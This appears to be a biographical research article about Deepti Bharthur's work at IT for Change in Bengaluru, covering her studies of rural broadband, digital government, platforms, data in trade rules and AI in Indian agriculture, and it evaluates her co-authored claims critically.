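# Deepti Bharthur: research career at IT for Change in Bengaluru

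## Education, roles at IT for Change and collaborators

Deepti Bharthur is an Indian researcher who studies how governments and companies use digital technology, and who gains or loses from it. She completed a doctorate in media and communication at Bowling Green State University, in Ohio, in 2015, and then worked at IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru, first as a research associate and later as a research fellow. She wrote most of her published work there with colleagues.

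IT for Change does research, advocacy and field projects on digital technology and social justice. Its thinking draws on Southern critiques of mainstream development, according to *Anita Gurumurthy*, Internet Policy Review's profile of the organisation's executive director. Broadly, the critics argue that the standard advice to poor countries, to open their markets, adopt the technology and catch up, suits the rich countries that give it. Besides policy researchers, the organisation's staff page, *ITfC Team*, lists people who train schoolteachers, translate free software into Kannada, and run community telecentres and film projects through Prakriye, a field centre in Mysuru.

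The researchers write mostly about the Global South, a term used in debates on trade, technology and development for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Much of their work concerns platforms, which are digital services that connect buyers, sellers, workers or users, set the terms on which they deal and collect data from them. A taxi app, for example, matches a driver with a passenger, sets the fare and the commission, and records the trip. Datafication means turning activities and relationships into data that someone can store, analyse and act on. With enough trips on record, the taxi company can predict demand, adjust prices and rank its drivers. It may do this in dozens of countries but keep the data and profits in one, which is why platforms matter to debates about the Global South.

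### The doctorate

Bowling Green State University's *Media and Communication Ph.D. Dissertations* lists Bharthur's dissertation as *Bridging the Last Mile: An Exploration of ICT Policy Through Bharatnet* (ICT is information and communication technology). *Bengaluru Team*, an older IT for Change staff page, gives its subject as "the policy architecture of rural connectivity in India", meaning the programmes, agencies and rules the Indian state uses to try to bring the internet to villages. The page mentions no earlier degree.

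BharatNet is the largest of those programmes. According to *The Evolution of BharatNet*, a policy brief from the Indian economic think tank ICRIER, the government launched it in 2011 to bring affordable, high-quality broadband to rural and remote areas. It was originally called the National Optical Fibre Network. Deccan Herald describes it as a "middle mile" project, in which the state would extend its existing fibre from block headquarters (a block is a subdivision of a district) to about 250,000 gram panchayats, the elected village councils. The plan deliberately left the last mile, from the gram panchayats onward, to private companies, which the government expected to lease bandwidth and sell internet service.

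The phrase "last mile" in Bharthur's title therefore fits the stretch that the state did not plan to build, though people in telecoms policy also use it loosely for reaching a village at all. The plan depended on private companies taking part. Some years after the dissertation, when the government was preparing a public-private phase in 16 states, Deccan Herald reported that some 157,000 councils were ready for service and about 89,000 had a fibre connection. ICRIER's first lesson from the project's history is that the government should plan for construction, use of the network and revenue together. Neither source is evidence of what Bharthur found in 2015, but both help explain why BharatNet is a good case for a student of policy, since a cable can reach the village council and still leave the households around it offline.

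Her later subjects follow fairly naturally from this. By 2016 she was writing about digital government. A 2017 paper in *Deepti Bharthur*, IT for Change's list of her work, discusses e-governance, the use of digital systems to deliver public services and manage dealings between citizens and the state, and particularly what it means for marginalised groups. Lacking an internet connection is a much bigger problem for a household once the pension office moves online than when the internet is mainly for entertainment. The dissertation and the early papers both deal more with the legal and policy arrangements around a technology than with the technology itself. These connections are inferred from titles and summaries, and no source gives Bharthur's own account of how she moved from rural broadband to platforms and AI.

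### From Research Associate to independent researcher

No source gives her joining date either. The two oldest papers on IT for Change's *Deepti Bharthur* page are from 2016, and both are about new technological practices in government and the gaps in Indian law and policy around them. She was therefore writing for the organisation within about a year of her doctorate.

The rest of the sequence is documented only in short biographical notes, most of them undated, which go out of date and which organisations copy from one another. Three of Bharthur's notes use almost the same sentence, that she "contributes to academic, action, and policy research" on e-governance and digital citizenship, the data economy, platforms and digital exclusions. (In action research, investigators take part in the change they are studying.) Two of the three give her title as Research Associate and the third describes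 her as an independent researcher. Her title was therefore updated without any change to her listed interests, so the titles and duties are the parts worth comparing.

The note on Bharthur in the staff page *Bengaluru Team*, which lists her as a Research Associate, is probably the earliest and probably dates from 2017 or early 2018. One colleague on the page had held his post since November 2016. Another was running a study of legal responses to technology-mediated violence against women in India and Bangladesh, and what looks like the same study is listed under 2017–18 in IT for Change's *Nandini Chami Curriculum Vitae 2018* (2018). Chami, a colleague of Bharthur's, is a Senior Research Associate on the staff page and already Deputy Director in the CV.

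Besides doing research, Bharthur by then led fund-raising and grant development for the organisation, and she had coordinated and helped to develop digital interventions for gender training. The fund-raising is relevant to her research because a grant proposal usually sets a project's question, its countries and much of its method before work begins. IT for Change does not name the grants she worked on, so her influence on the design of any one project is unknown.

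OpenGlobalRights' *Deepti Bharthur*, a contributor's note on a human rights website, also has her as a research associate and adds no duties.

A later version of the *ITfC Team* page lists her as a Research Fellow. She still worked on grants and the design of gender training, and she now also managed Bot Populi, IT for Change's online magazine, and worked on a project about data in Bengaluru. IT for Change describes Sohel Sarkar, a communications consultant, as also being in charge of the magazine, and Tanvi Kanchan, another consultant, as producing and hosting its podcast. The staff entries don't show whether Bharthur and Sarkar shared the job or held it one after the other.

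The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes platforms that belong to their workers or users, also introduced Bharthur as a Research Fellow, but described her field more narrowly. It gave her field as the digital economy, and within it Big Tech (the few largest technology companies, such as Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft), its corporate power and the regulation of platforms. She also coordinated DataSyn, a monthly newsletter on Big Tech. The Research Associate notes had listed e-governance first and platforms further down. Her publications shifted similarly, from digital government in 2016 and 2017 to e-commerce and platforms in 2018 and 2019, so the change was in her work as well as in how the Consortium described her.

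Bot Populi's author page, *Deepti Bharthur*, describes her as an "independent researcher", but the magazine can update that page at any time, so the label may not reflect her position when she wrote the articles listed there. In 2021 IT for Change announced an essay by "IT for Change's Deepti Bharthur" and a co-author. In September 2023 she and Anita Gurumurthy answered a call for papers on AI governance from the office of the UN's technology envoy, and IT for Change's list of her work runs to January 2024. On 3 December 2026 the organisation's team page did not list her among the staff or consultants. Together with the Bot Populi label, this suggests that she has left, but no source gives a departure date or a current post.

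### Colleagues and co-authors

Bharthur's most frequent co-author is Anita Gurumurthy, a founding member of IT for Change and its Executive Director. (Gurumurthy Kasinathan, the co-founder who leads the organisation's education work, is a different person.) Anita Gurumurthy leads the research on data and AI governance, platform regulation and feminist approaches to digital justice. She belongs to a UN working group on data governance, according to IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team*, and has helped to lead digital policy work for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20 countries. This partly explains why so much of the organisation's writing is intended first for a UN office or an intergovernmental meeting.

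Anita Gurumurthy was Bharthur's research leader as well as her director. Gurumurthy's CV (IT for Change, *Anita Gurumurthy*, 2021) lists her as lead researcher of Voice or Chatter, a 2016–17 study of how citizens deal with government through digital technology, and as principal investigator of a 14-country study of platform policy from 2017 to 2019. Bharthur lists the synthesis report of Voice or Chatter and the research framework of the platform study among her publications.

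Nandini Chami, now Deputy Director and Fellow, works on digital rights and development and on the political economy of women's rights in the information society. She has a master's degree in urban and rural community development from the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, and she supports Prakriye's training programmes for women's groups and rural girls. She was co-investigator on the platform policy study. Her 2018 CV lists eighteen key publications, of which she wrote fifteen with Gurumurthy, three alone and none with Bharthur. The list is a selection, but it suggests that Gurumurthy had a long-running writing partnership with Chami alongside the one with Bharthur.

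Bharthur's other co-authors worked with her on particular subjects. Jai Vipra worked with her on the platform research. Shreeja Sen, a Research Associate with degrees in law and public policy who had reported on the courts for the newspaper *Mint*, led IT for Change's research on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. Amay Korjan, a research consultant with a background in philosophy and sociology, worked on policy positions for different parts of the digital economy. Sreyan Chatterjee, a lawyer and consultant, studied how technology changes working conditions. Ankita Aggarwal co-wrote the 2021 essay on feminism and the online public sphere with Bharthur.

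| Co-author | Work with Bharthur | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anita Gurumurthy | Response to the UN technology envoy's call for papers (2023) | Global AI governance |
| Ankita Aggarwal | "Reclaiming a Feminist Digital Public Sphere from the Margins" (2021) | Feminism and public debate online |
| Shreeja Sen | "The Big Wave of Platform Regulation is Here" | Platform regulation |
| Shreeja Sen | "Great Men Simply Know Better" | The takeover of Twitter |
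| Shreeja Sen and Amay Korjan | "Dismantling Digital Enclosures" | The power of Big Tech |
| Sreyan Chatterjee | "Glass Half-full?" | Workers in the digital economy |

All this shared writing makes it hard to say what Bharthur herself thinks. Each author agreed to put her name to the text, so a reader may fairly hold each of them to it as a published position, but co-authorship does not show who had the idea, who drafted which pages, or who gave way when they disagreed. The order of the names is little help. Gurumurthy comes first on all fifteen of the publications she shares with Chami in the 2018 CV, which could reflect either a convention of listing the director first or the director doing most of the writing. It is therefore safest to attribute a view to everyone credited on the text in which it appears.

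Bharthur's job also makes it harder to tell which views are her own. IT for Change is an advocacy organisation with its own positions on trade, data and AI. Some of the texts on her list are submissions to official bodies. One, from 2018, was meant to persuade an intergovernmental group of experts on e-commerce to take up the question of data in digital trade rules. Someone who drafts a submission for an advocacy organisation is making the organisation's case. She may well agree with every line, since people tend to choose such jobs because they agree, but the document alone is weak evidence of how strongly she holds the view or whether she would have put it differently on her own.

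Repetition across different co-authors is somewhat better evidence of Bharthur's own views. If a claim appears in a paper by Gurumurthy and Bharthur and again in an article Bharthur wrote with Sen or Chatterjee, it is more likely to be hers, because she is the only person who wrote both. It is not much more likely, though, because Sen, Korjan and Chatterjee all worked for IT for Change and the articles appeared in its own magazine, so a view shared within the organisation could also explain the repetition. The dissertation avoids this problem because a doctoral candidate is solely responsible for the text, but it is about rural broadband policy, and she finished it before she wrote the work on platforms and AI.

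## Research on digital government and democracy, 2016 to 2020

At IT for Change, Bharthur moved from rural broadband, the subject of her dissertation, to what happens when people, with or without an internet connection, need something from the state. Anita Gurumurthy led the study Voice or Chatter, which began in March 2016 and looked at websites, text messages and online consultations. She coordinated it with Bharthur and Chami, and the three wanted to know under what conditions contact through these channels makes government more democratic.

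### Eight countries

Making All Voices Count, a grants programme on technology and civic engagement, funded the research. Gurumurthy, Bharthur and Chami (2017) name the programme's backers in *Voice or chatter?* as the British, American and Swedish aid agencies and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. Hivos, a Dutch charity, ran the programme with the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton and Ushahidi, which makes mapping software. Street traders in Durban used Ushahidi's software in the South African case, one of the more favourable ones, so Ushahidi had an interest in that result.

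| Country | Initiative | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Online consultations on an internet rights law, the Marco Civil, and on copyright | Rich debate on the Marco Civil, but politicians and lobbies settled the final text |
| Colombia | Urna de Cristal, a government site for questions and complaints | Old political rivalries and distrust carried over online |
| India | Rajasthan Sampark, a state complaints portal | Little accountability until a social movement filed complaints in bulk |
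| Netherlands | Ons Geld, a petition on who should create money | Over 113,000 signatures and a debate in parliament, with little discussion online |
| Philippines | A government open data portal | Three agencies supplied most of the data |
| South Africa | A map of hazards in Durban's Warwick market | Fire-safety training and talks with the city, but an uncertain future without the charity that ran it |
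| Spain | Decidim Barcelona, a city planning platform | Residents' proposals could enter the city plan, subject to a council veto |
| Uruguay | Consultations on an open government plan | A standing working group of officials and civil society |

The researchers interpreted these cases using structuration theory, which the British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed. Its central idea is that people draw on existing rules and resources when they act, and that their actions sustain or change those rules. For example, a villager may know which clerk to see about a late food ration, and each visit she makes helps to sustain an unwritten rule about how people complain. If the government moves complaints to a website, the rule lapses and her knowledge loses its value, even though no law has changed.

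Gurumurthy and colleagues applied this by looking at what officials and citizens understood by participation, what each thought the other owed them, and who had power over whom. They asked about all of these from the government's side and from the citizen's, and separately for institutions and for technology, which makes twelve sets of questions. Each country team then wrote a background report and a case study, using official documents and interviews with people involved. (One passage gives Kenya as a ninth site, but there is no Kenyan case study, so it is probably left over from an earlier plan.)

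The teams deliberately picked cases on which there was plenty of information. This suits a study of how a portal helps people or shuts them out, but eight cases chosen this way can't show how often either happens. The teams also did not measure whether people fared better or worse than they had at the old government office.

Gurumurthy and colleagues concluded overall that citizens' influence over decisions was "at best, indirect and limited". Barcelona was the main exception. The city checked voters against the municipal register once and kept no personal data afterwards, and people could take part under a pseudonym. Staff set up kiosks around the city, added proposals from face-to-face meetings to the platform, and let everyone follow a proposal until the council accepted, merged or rejected it. The researchers attributed Barcelona's results to political commitment as well as software,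 which seems right, since a party that grew out of a protest movement had just won the city council. But the exercise they studied lasted two months in early 2016, and they acknowledged there were too few cases to judge the longer-term effects of such experiments.

Based on the contrast between Barcelona and the other cases, they recommend that governments treat participation as a matter of political equality, keep offline alternatives open, and involve citizens in designing the technology. They also want governments to guarantee enforceable rights to information, privacy and redress. In the Philippines, for example, officials published thousands of files on the portal, but courts and legislators had no duty to join because no freedom of information law backed the scheme.

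The synthesis report came out in September 2017. That date appears on its cover and on the project page, IT for Change's *Voice or Chatter*, and the Institute of Development Studies added Gurumurthy and colleagues' text to its online repository on 13 September 2017. *Digital Rights, Development & Democracy*, a chapter of IT for Change's annual report, mistakenly gives the date as July 2018.

### A complaints portal in Rajasthan

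Bharthur is the only named author of the Indian case study, for which Amrita Vasudevan provided research support, so it is a better guide to Bharthur's own work than most of the texts on her list. The study is about Rajasthan Sampark, a website where residents of the state can complain about any department. The software sends the complaint to the right office, and the complainant can follow it, send reminders, rate the outcome and reopen the case. Some departments have set it to pass a complaint to a more senior official after 30 days of inaction. The design also includes a call centre, local help centres and a visit from an official once the case is closed.

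Gurumurthy and colleagues recount from the case study that, in practice, the call centre and help centres often sent people back to the website. One woman complained that she had no drinking water and was told that her village had a working pump. It did, but the dominant castes would not let her use it because she was a Dalit, a member of the castes historically treated as untouchable. The portal had no way to bring out this underlying problem. The example is good evidence that the portal failed her. It is weaker evidence that a conversation would have gone better, because a clerk at a counter might have given her the same answer, and for worse reasons.

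Early in the project, the researchers had also worried, in a project blog, IT for Change's *Voice or Chatter* (2016), that villagers who once negotiated with local officials as a group might now have to file complaints one by one. Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), a workers' and peasants' organisation, found a way round this. Its volunteers and their partners travelled through the state for 100 days and collected over 40,000 complaints, many from people who had stopped receiving rations, wages or pensions. MKSS then persuaded officials to give its complaints a shared tag, which the portal's technical team normally created only for government users. MKSS used the tag to track the complaints together and took the results into face-to-face meetings with bureaucrats.

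People acted collectively through a system for individual complaints, but this took an experienced organisation, three months of fieldwork and a favour from the technical team. Most villages with a broken pump have none of these. The state did not publish how many complaints it received or what share it resolved, so outsiders could not tell whether ordinary users got their problems fixed.

### Digital by default

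While coordinating the country studies, Gurumurthy, Chami and Bharthur also wrote about India as a whole. *Democratic accountability in the digital age* (2016) argues that two changes were weakening the state's accountability. The first is "governance by networks", in which private companies take over work that public officials used to do. The second is "rule by data", in which officials rely less on asking people what they want and more on inferring it from the data they leave behind. Poor people have less access to digital services and leave less data, so a government that relies on such data will tend to underestimate their needs, even if nobody intends it.

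The brief's welfare example concerns Aadhaar, India's identity number, which the government links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Democratic Accountability in the Digital Age*, 95% of adults had a number by then and over 67% of rural households had a mobile phone, but only about 27% of villages had a bank within five kilometres. Someone with both a number and a phone could therefore still face a long trip to collect a cash benefit. Gurumurthy and colleagues also objected that the guidelines for the government's Smart Cities programme did not require cities to keep civic data in common ownership, which left technology suppliers free to restrict access to it.

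They wanted standards for digital services that guarantee citizens' rights, laws on privacy and the social ownership of data, rules for online participation, and legal checks on companies that do the state's work. In November 2016, IT for Change held a workshop in New Delhi with MKSS and three other organisations to turn these ideas into a charter. A smaller group later agreed to form a coalition for legal reform, according to IT for Change's workshop page, *Democratic Accountability in the Digital Age*.

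IT for Change's list of Bharthur's work includes a 2017 paper on e-governance but does not give its title. The paper is probably *A citizenship in crisis* (Gurumurthy, Bharthur and Chami, 2017), a policy brief that proposes the charter and warns that digital government could damage democracy unless citizens help to shape it. The year and subject match, but the entry is too short to confirm this.

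Gurumurthy and colleagues develop the argument about marginal groups more fully in the synthesis report, published the same month as that brief. Before digital identification, they write, people could often establish who they were through their community. Now claimants must prove their identity themselves, and anyone the system does not recognise may be unable to claim even basic entitlements. Poor people's familiar ways of getting help, such as going as a group or finding a sympathetic official, stop working. Corrupt officials have a new excuse for a missing payment, since they can blame the machine and the claimant cannot check. The people with the least power to protect their privacy have to reveal the most about themselves, while it becomes harder for them to see what the state is doing.

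After ten years, it is harder to defend Aadhaar's problems as those of any new system. Ngullie (2026), in *The Social and Ethical Implications of Aadhaar in India's Public Distribution System*, reports from fieldwork in Nagaland that Aadhaar has led to exclusions from subsidised food. In April 2026 campaigners and researchers met in Ranchi to discuss the same problem across several states, according to LibTech India's *Aadhaar, Digital Rights and Welfare Delivery* (2026). A defender of Aadhaar could also fairly argue that, for most recipients, a regular bank payment is better than cash that passes through several hands, and the Indian study has no figures to answer this.

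### The algorithmic turn

Two of the three coordinators, Gurumurthy and Bharthur (2018), widened the argument from public services to elections in *Democracy and the Algorithmic Turn*, an essay for the human rights journal *Sur*. They define the algorithmic turn as the "central and strategic role" of data processing and automated reasoning in elections, governance and decision-making. The definition covers both a campaign that chooses which voters see an advertisement and a welfare office that strikes a name off a list. In both cases, somebody uses data about people to decide how to treat them, and those people usually can't see how.

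Gurumurthy and Bharthur begin their discussion of elections with the shift from public campaigns to private sentiment. Opponents can hear and answer a public speech, but a message aimed at one voter's fears may reach nobody else. Automated accounts, or bots, also distort what appears to be popular. In Mexico in 2012, campaigners used thousands of them to push topics up Twitter's trending list and start pointless quarrels. Meanwhile, people sort themselves into groups that share their opinions, which erodes the common knowledge that public debate depends on. Gurumurthy and Bharthur accept that data can also help a poor candidate reach voters cheaply, but they doubt that this will matter much while an elite controls the platforms.

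Their most detailed figures concern #MacronLeaks, the hashtag under which people spread Emmanuel Macron's hacked campaign emails, mixed with forgeries, just before the French presidential election of May 2017. They cite an Oxford Internet Institute analysis which found that 3% of the accounts produced 50% of the content. On average, each of these accounts produced roughly 32 times as much content as each of the others.

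That is a very lopsided conversation, but it doesn't show that the busy accounts were bots, as Gurumurthy and Bharthur call them, because some people post all day. They add that these accounts sent 1,500 tweets an hour, which drew 9,500 retweets, and that the material reached over 22.8 million users every hour on election day. If the retweets are also an hourly total, that makes 11,000 posts an hour and about 2,070 users for each. The 22.8 million looks like the sum of the accounts' followers, which would count a person who follows five of the accounts five times and include people who were asleep or had no vote in France. Macron won easily in any case. The figures are decent evidence that a small group can flood a hashtag, but almost no evidence of an effect on votes.

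Gurumurthy and Bharthur make a stronger claim in the essay when they write that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, had "engineered victories" for the Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum and for Donald Trump. They took this from *The Guardian*'s reports, which appeared while they were writing. The claim has not held up. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported after a long investigation that the company had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. She also found that its methods were mostly familiar and used widely available technology. The company did work for Trump's campaign, as did many other firms, but that does not prove it caused his victory.

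The essay's conclusion that voters were being manipulated towards particular outcomes depends on Cambridge Analytica and #MacronLeaks, and is much weaker without them. Its complaint that companies took people's data without proper consent does not depend on any effect on the result. The half of the essay about government doesn't either, since it is based mainly on Voice or Chatter and on other researchers' work on welfare.

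In that half, Gurumurthy and Bharthur describe how automated decisions based on incorrect data cut off large numbers of people from Indian welfare. They expect any system to make mistakes, but they find it indefensible that nobody had planned for them, so people who depended on the benefits had no way to challenge the decision. They think officials could do this because a belief in the "sanctity of data" let them present a political choice about whom to exclude as a neutral way of stopping fraud. The essay doesn't give the number of people affected or the share wrongly excluded, so it can't show whether the savings were worth the errors. But the objection about appeals holds at almost any error rate, because even a rare mistake can ruin someone with no other income.

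Simple software can stop someone's pension by comparing a name with a faulty list, and a government could do the same damage more slowly with paper records. Gurumurthy and Bharthur call for "technological due process", the legal scholar Danielle Citron's term for applying the protections of a fair hearing to automated decisions. They also want people to have the right to receive an explanation and contest the result. They welcome the EU's data protection regulation and a New York City task force on automated decisions as steps in this direction.

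An explanation on its own may not do much good. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported on Dhapu Devi, an elderly woman in Rajasthan whose pension stopped because records listed her as dead. Her family knew what was wrong. They had taken her to a digital service centre at least four times, but the scanner could not read her worn fingerprints. The head of the village council had certified in 2023 that she was alive. She needed an official with the power and the duty to correct the record. Due process in the full sense would cover this, so it is the more important of the two demands, at least for welfare.

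Gurumurthy and Bharthur also propose that governments treat some data as a collective good under public oversight, while protecting personal data and giving people control over it. They worry that public systems turn into private stores of data. The 2017 synthesis report has the best example. South Africa's social security agency hired the company Cash Paymaster Services to pay welfare grants, and the company used the database of recipients to deduct money for airtime, electricity and loans from its sister firms. The Constitutional Court declared the contract invalid in 2013, but the agency never built a replacement. When the contract was about to end in 2017, the company threatened to leave and take the database with it. The court let it continue for one more year and ruled that a contractor could not claim to own the data.

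Public ownership would have removed that threat, but a state that holds data for the public can also use it for surveillance. Elsewhere in the essay, Gurumurthy and Bharthur criticise Singapore for pooling public and private databases into a system that informs policy on everything from immigration to schools, with few privacy safeguards. They propose data protection law and oversight to address this risk, but do not say who would provide the oversight.

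### The right to development

Later in 2018, Gurumurthy and Bharthur published *What "datafication" means for the right to development*, an essay for the website OpenGlobalRights. The UN General Assembly declared this right in 1986 as the right of people everywhere to take part in economic, social and cultural development and to benefit from it. Gurumurthy and Bharthur argue that global data policies have tilted innovation in favour of rich countries. They extend the argument to culture, where people's access to the films and music they choose may come to depend on a few digital intermediaries. They see some promise in projects that use AI for social justice, but they want a binding global code of ethics that would rule out uses of AI contrary to international law and human rights. They also want states to do more to govern data.

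Bharthur and Arne Hintz of Cardiff University also proposed a 90-minute round table for the 2018 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The proposal, IGF's *#Hate-fake-deny* (2018), covered data-driven government, misinformation and citizens' participation. It listed Bharthur as moderator and one of six speakers, four of whom had confirmed. The sources do not establish whether the session took place.

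### Spoorti

In March 2018 IT for Change launched Spoorti, a two-year practical experiment with community-owned data in G. Baiyappanahalli, a neighbourhood of Bengaluru, with money from the UN Democracy Fund. Its partners were the Center for Study of Science, Technology and Policy and the Association for Voluntary Action and Service, which already worked in the neighbourhood. IT for Change recruited 24 young men and women as "data and information stewards". They were to learn to run a system for recording complaints about water, sanitation and health, and to organise their neighbours around what it showed.

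The idea reverses the arrangement in Rajasthan, where the state owned the portal and MKSS had to ask for a tag before it could see its own complaints together. In G. Baiyappanahalli, residents would hold the records from the start and could take evidence of a pattern to the authorities, such as a street where the water fails every week. Both arrangements share a weakness, because someone in government still has to respond. IT for Change knew this and planned to explore how the community's system could connect to the official ones.

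The Bengaluru data project in Bharthur's staff entry is probably Spoorti, since the city and subject match, but IT for Change did not name the project's leader in its account of the launch. The account dates from the project's first months, before most of the training took place, so it is unknown whether the stewards got any drains fixed.

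## Research on platforms, trade and AI in agriculture, 2017 to 2020

Bharthur and her colleagues had worried in their work on digital government about private companies taking over what public officials used to do. From 2017 to 2019 they studied these companies in a project called Policy Frameworks for Digital Platforms: Moving from Openness to Inclusion. Gurumurthy led the project, with Bharthur and Chami as co-investigators, and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded it. The team wanted to know how platforms distribute power among the people and businesses that depend on them, and which laws and institutions could stop platforms from making societies more unequal.

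### Fourteen countries

*Platform Planet* (Gurumurthy, Bharthur and colleagues, 2019), the project's final report, brings together 12 studies from 14 countries. Ten are about particular industries, including taxi apps in South Africa, domestic work in the Philippines and film streaming in Brazil, and two are about law in Europe. IT for Change found its collaborators through an open call in August 2017, which drew 62 applications from 32 countries. Gurumurthy and Bharthur did the Indian study themselves.

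IT for Change published a research framework in March 2018 to give the teams common questions. The organisation built it from the teams' own proposals, according to Gurumurthy in *Towards a Research Framework*. The framework treats a platform as infrastructure on which people deal with one another. A team first maps who takes part, what rules they follow and who gets the value the platform creates. It then looks at the effects on development, under the headings of inclusion, choices, capabilities, location and identity, and finally at policy. For a taxi app, this would mean finding out who sets the fare, then whether drivers have more or fewer choices than before, and then which laws could change either of these.

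Each team applied the parts of the framework that suited its case and used its own methods. For example, the researchers in China ran surveys and observed workers, while those in Nigeria relied on interviews and focus groups. Gurumurthy and colleagues then extracted the main points from every study and debated the themes. Like *Voice or Chatter*, the project can show how something happens but not how often it happens.

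Gurumurthy and colleagues attribute the power of large platforms mainly to an "intelligence premium", the advantage a company gains by being the first to build digital intelligence. IT for Change uses "digital intelligence" to mean the capacity to predict and decide that comes from large stores of data, including AI. MercadoLibre, a Latin American company, runs an online marketplace and has added payments, delivery, advertising and loans to sellers. Each service can make the next one easier to provide. Payment records show what a shop earns, which helps the company judge whether the shop can repay a loan, and a shop that has borrowed has another reason to stay on the platform. Gurumurthy and colleagues report that the lending reached people without bank accounts and also made small businesses more dependent on the company.

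They are less balanced about Prezzta, a Uruguayan platform that matches borrowers with lenders. Its software rejects over 85% of loan applications as too risky, which they cite as an example of a platform deciding who can take part in a market. But they give no rejection rate for banks. The team that studied Uruguay also found that the credit-scoring software on such platforms allowed lower interest rates and let more people borrow.

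Gurumurthy and colleagues conclude that a platform's effects depend on who owns it, who controls its data and algorithms, and who gets the value. The owner can be a private company, a community or the state. Control can rest with the management, the participants or the public, and the value can go to the owners, a defined group or society at large. That allows 27 combinations, of which they name four:

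- dominant platforms, such as Uber and Netflix
- public goods platforms, such as India's instant payments system
- social enterprises, such as Ekgaon, which sells farmers' produce
- the solidarity economy, such as Thingery, which runs neighbourhood lending libraries for household goods in Vancouver

They add that public ownership does not guarantee democratic control, which fits what they had already written about Aadhaar.

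They would require dominant companies to share data with competitors and let their services work together. They prefer this to breaking the companies up, which would lose the benefits of combining data. They like the precedent set by the Russian competition authority's decision on Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, which required the merged company to give Russian firms access to data it would later collect from farms.

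They also want communities to hold some data as a commons, with rules on who may use it, because large companies would gain the most from data that was free to everybody. They argue partly that data is "rivalrous", an economics term meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. This is a mistake, since two companies can use the same rainfall records without using them up. They are describing a company preventing others from using data, which is a good enough reason for access rules without the claim about rivalry.

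### Data and trade rules

The three investigators, Gurumurthy, Bharthur and Chami, had already made part of this argument to the UN in *Submission to Intergovernmental Group of Experts on E-commerce and the Digital Economy* (2018), for a session in Geneva that April on how developing countries could gain from e-commerce. According to IT for Change's summary, their main claim is that no measure to help local platforms compete on equal terms will work unless it deals with data in digital trade rules. *Data sovereignty*, IT for Change's extract from the submission, starts from the idea that a platform such as Amazon is more than a marketplace because it organises and controls the whole market around it.

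*Platform Planet* explains the reasoning more fully. Every sale on a large platform tells the company something about prices, buyers and sellers. Gurumurthy and colleagues write that Amazon uses this information to undercut independent sellers with its own brands. A local rival has few such records, so it predicts demand less well, attracts fewer customers and collects less data. A government might respond by requiring the foreign company to open a local office or disclose its source code, but several trade agreements that guarantee the free flow of data across borders also prohibit these requirements. A government that signs one may therefore give up its remedies before it has the expertise to use them. Poor countries also have less bargaining power. Even within the United States, Uber gives data to big cities, while smaller ones lack the leverage to demand it.

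Keeping data inside a country would not in itself help a local platform, since Amazon would still own its records if they were stored in Mumbai. Requiring companies to share data would help, and a rule on free data flows does not obviously forbid that. The argument is therefore stronger against the bans on requiring companies to open a local office or disclose source code, because a regulator could struggle to enforce a sharing order against a company that has no local presence and whose software it cannot inspect.

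At the same UN session, eBay's policy director, Hanne Melin, spoke of making sure that platforms can open up economic opportunities for small states, according to Digital Watch's *Intergovernmental Group of Experts on E-commerce and the Digital Economy* (2018). The discussion was largely about the barriers that keep firms in developing countries from exporting through global platforms. On this view, the danger is that these firms have too little access to Amazon or eBay. UNCTAD (2018), the UN trade and development body that hosted the session, also noted that platforms can connect remote areas with other countries. Supporters of free data flows add that exporters need orders, payments and customer records to cross borders, and that if every country required local servers, a small company would find the cost harder to bear than Amazon would.

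The project's own case studies give this view some support. In Nigeria, the researchers blamed the slow growth of local platforms on weak broadband, poor energy infrastructure, inadequate logistics and bank fraud, and found that e-commerce companies could not process more than 5,000 orders a day. New trade rules on data would not fix these problems. Gurumurthy and colleagues also want better infrastructure, so the finding does not contradict them, but it suggests that data is one obstacle among several and, in Nigeria, probably not the main one.

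Trade agreements also leave governments somewhat more room than *Platform Planet* suggests. The Trans-Pacific agreement, which it criticises, lets a government restrict data flows for a legitimate public policy objective if the restriction goes no further than necessary and is not disguised protectionism. That exception would cover many privacy laws, but it is much less useful to a government that openly wants to help local companies compete, the case Gurumurthy and colleagues care about most.

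### AI on Indian farms

In *Taking Stock of AI in Indian Agriculture*, Gurumurthy and Bharthur (2019) looked at what this competition for data might mean for farmers. The India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, commissioned the report and it came out that August. Gurumurthy and Bharthur interviewed startup founders, platform companies, experts and officials, and called the report a preliminary survey. It predates today's general-purpose AI models, so it mostly covers software that recognises images or makes predictions from past data.

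Gurumurthy and Bharthur divide the uses of AI in farming into robots, monitoring and prediction. Robots can sow, irrigate or harvest, and those of the American company Blue River spot weeds and spray them. Monitoring systems use drones, sensors or photographs to check crops and soil. Predictive models estimate things like the weather, prices or whether a farmer will repay a loan. In India, the two researchers found that large companies were adding such tools to their existing businesses, often with help from the state, while startups were trying to find customers. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, had named agriculture as a priority in its 2018 national AI strategy.

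| Company or programme | What it did in 2019 | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| UPL, a pesticide company, with Microsoft | Predicted pest attacks and phoned farmers automatically | Farmers |
| IBM with NITI Aayog | Combined weather, satellite and sensor data to give advice and predict yields | Farmers in several states |
| FarmerZone, a public-private project | Gave advice through an app, starting with potatoes | Farmers |
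| e-NAM, the national electronic market | Ran online auctions with digital grading | Farmers and traders |
| Intello Labs | Graded produce from photographs | Retailers, including Reliance and Amazon |
| Agricx | Graded produce from photographs | Cold stores and traders |
| Aarav Unmanned Systems | Mapped land with drones | State governments, seed and contract farming companies |
| Fasal | Measured growing conditions with sensors | Fruit and vegetable farmers, a wine company |

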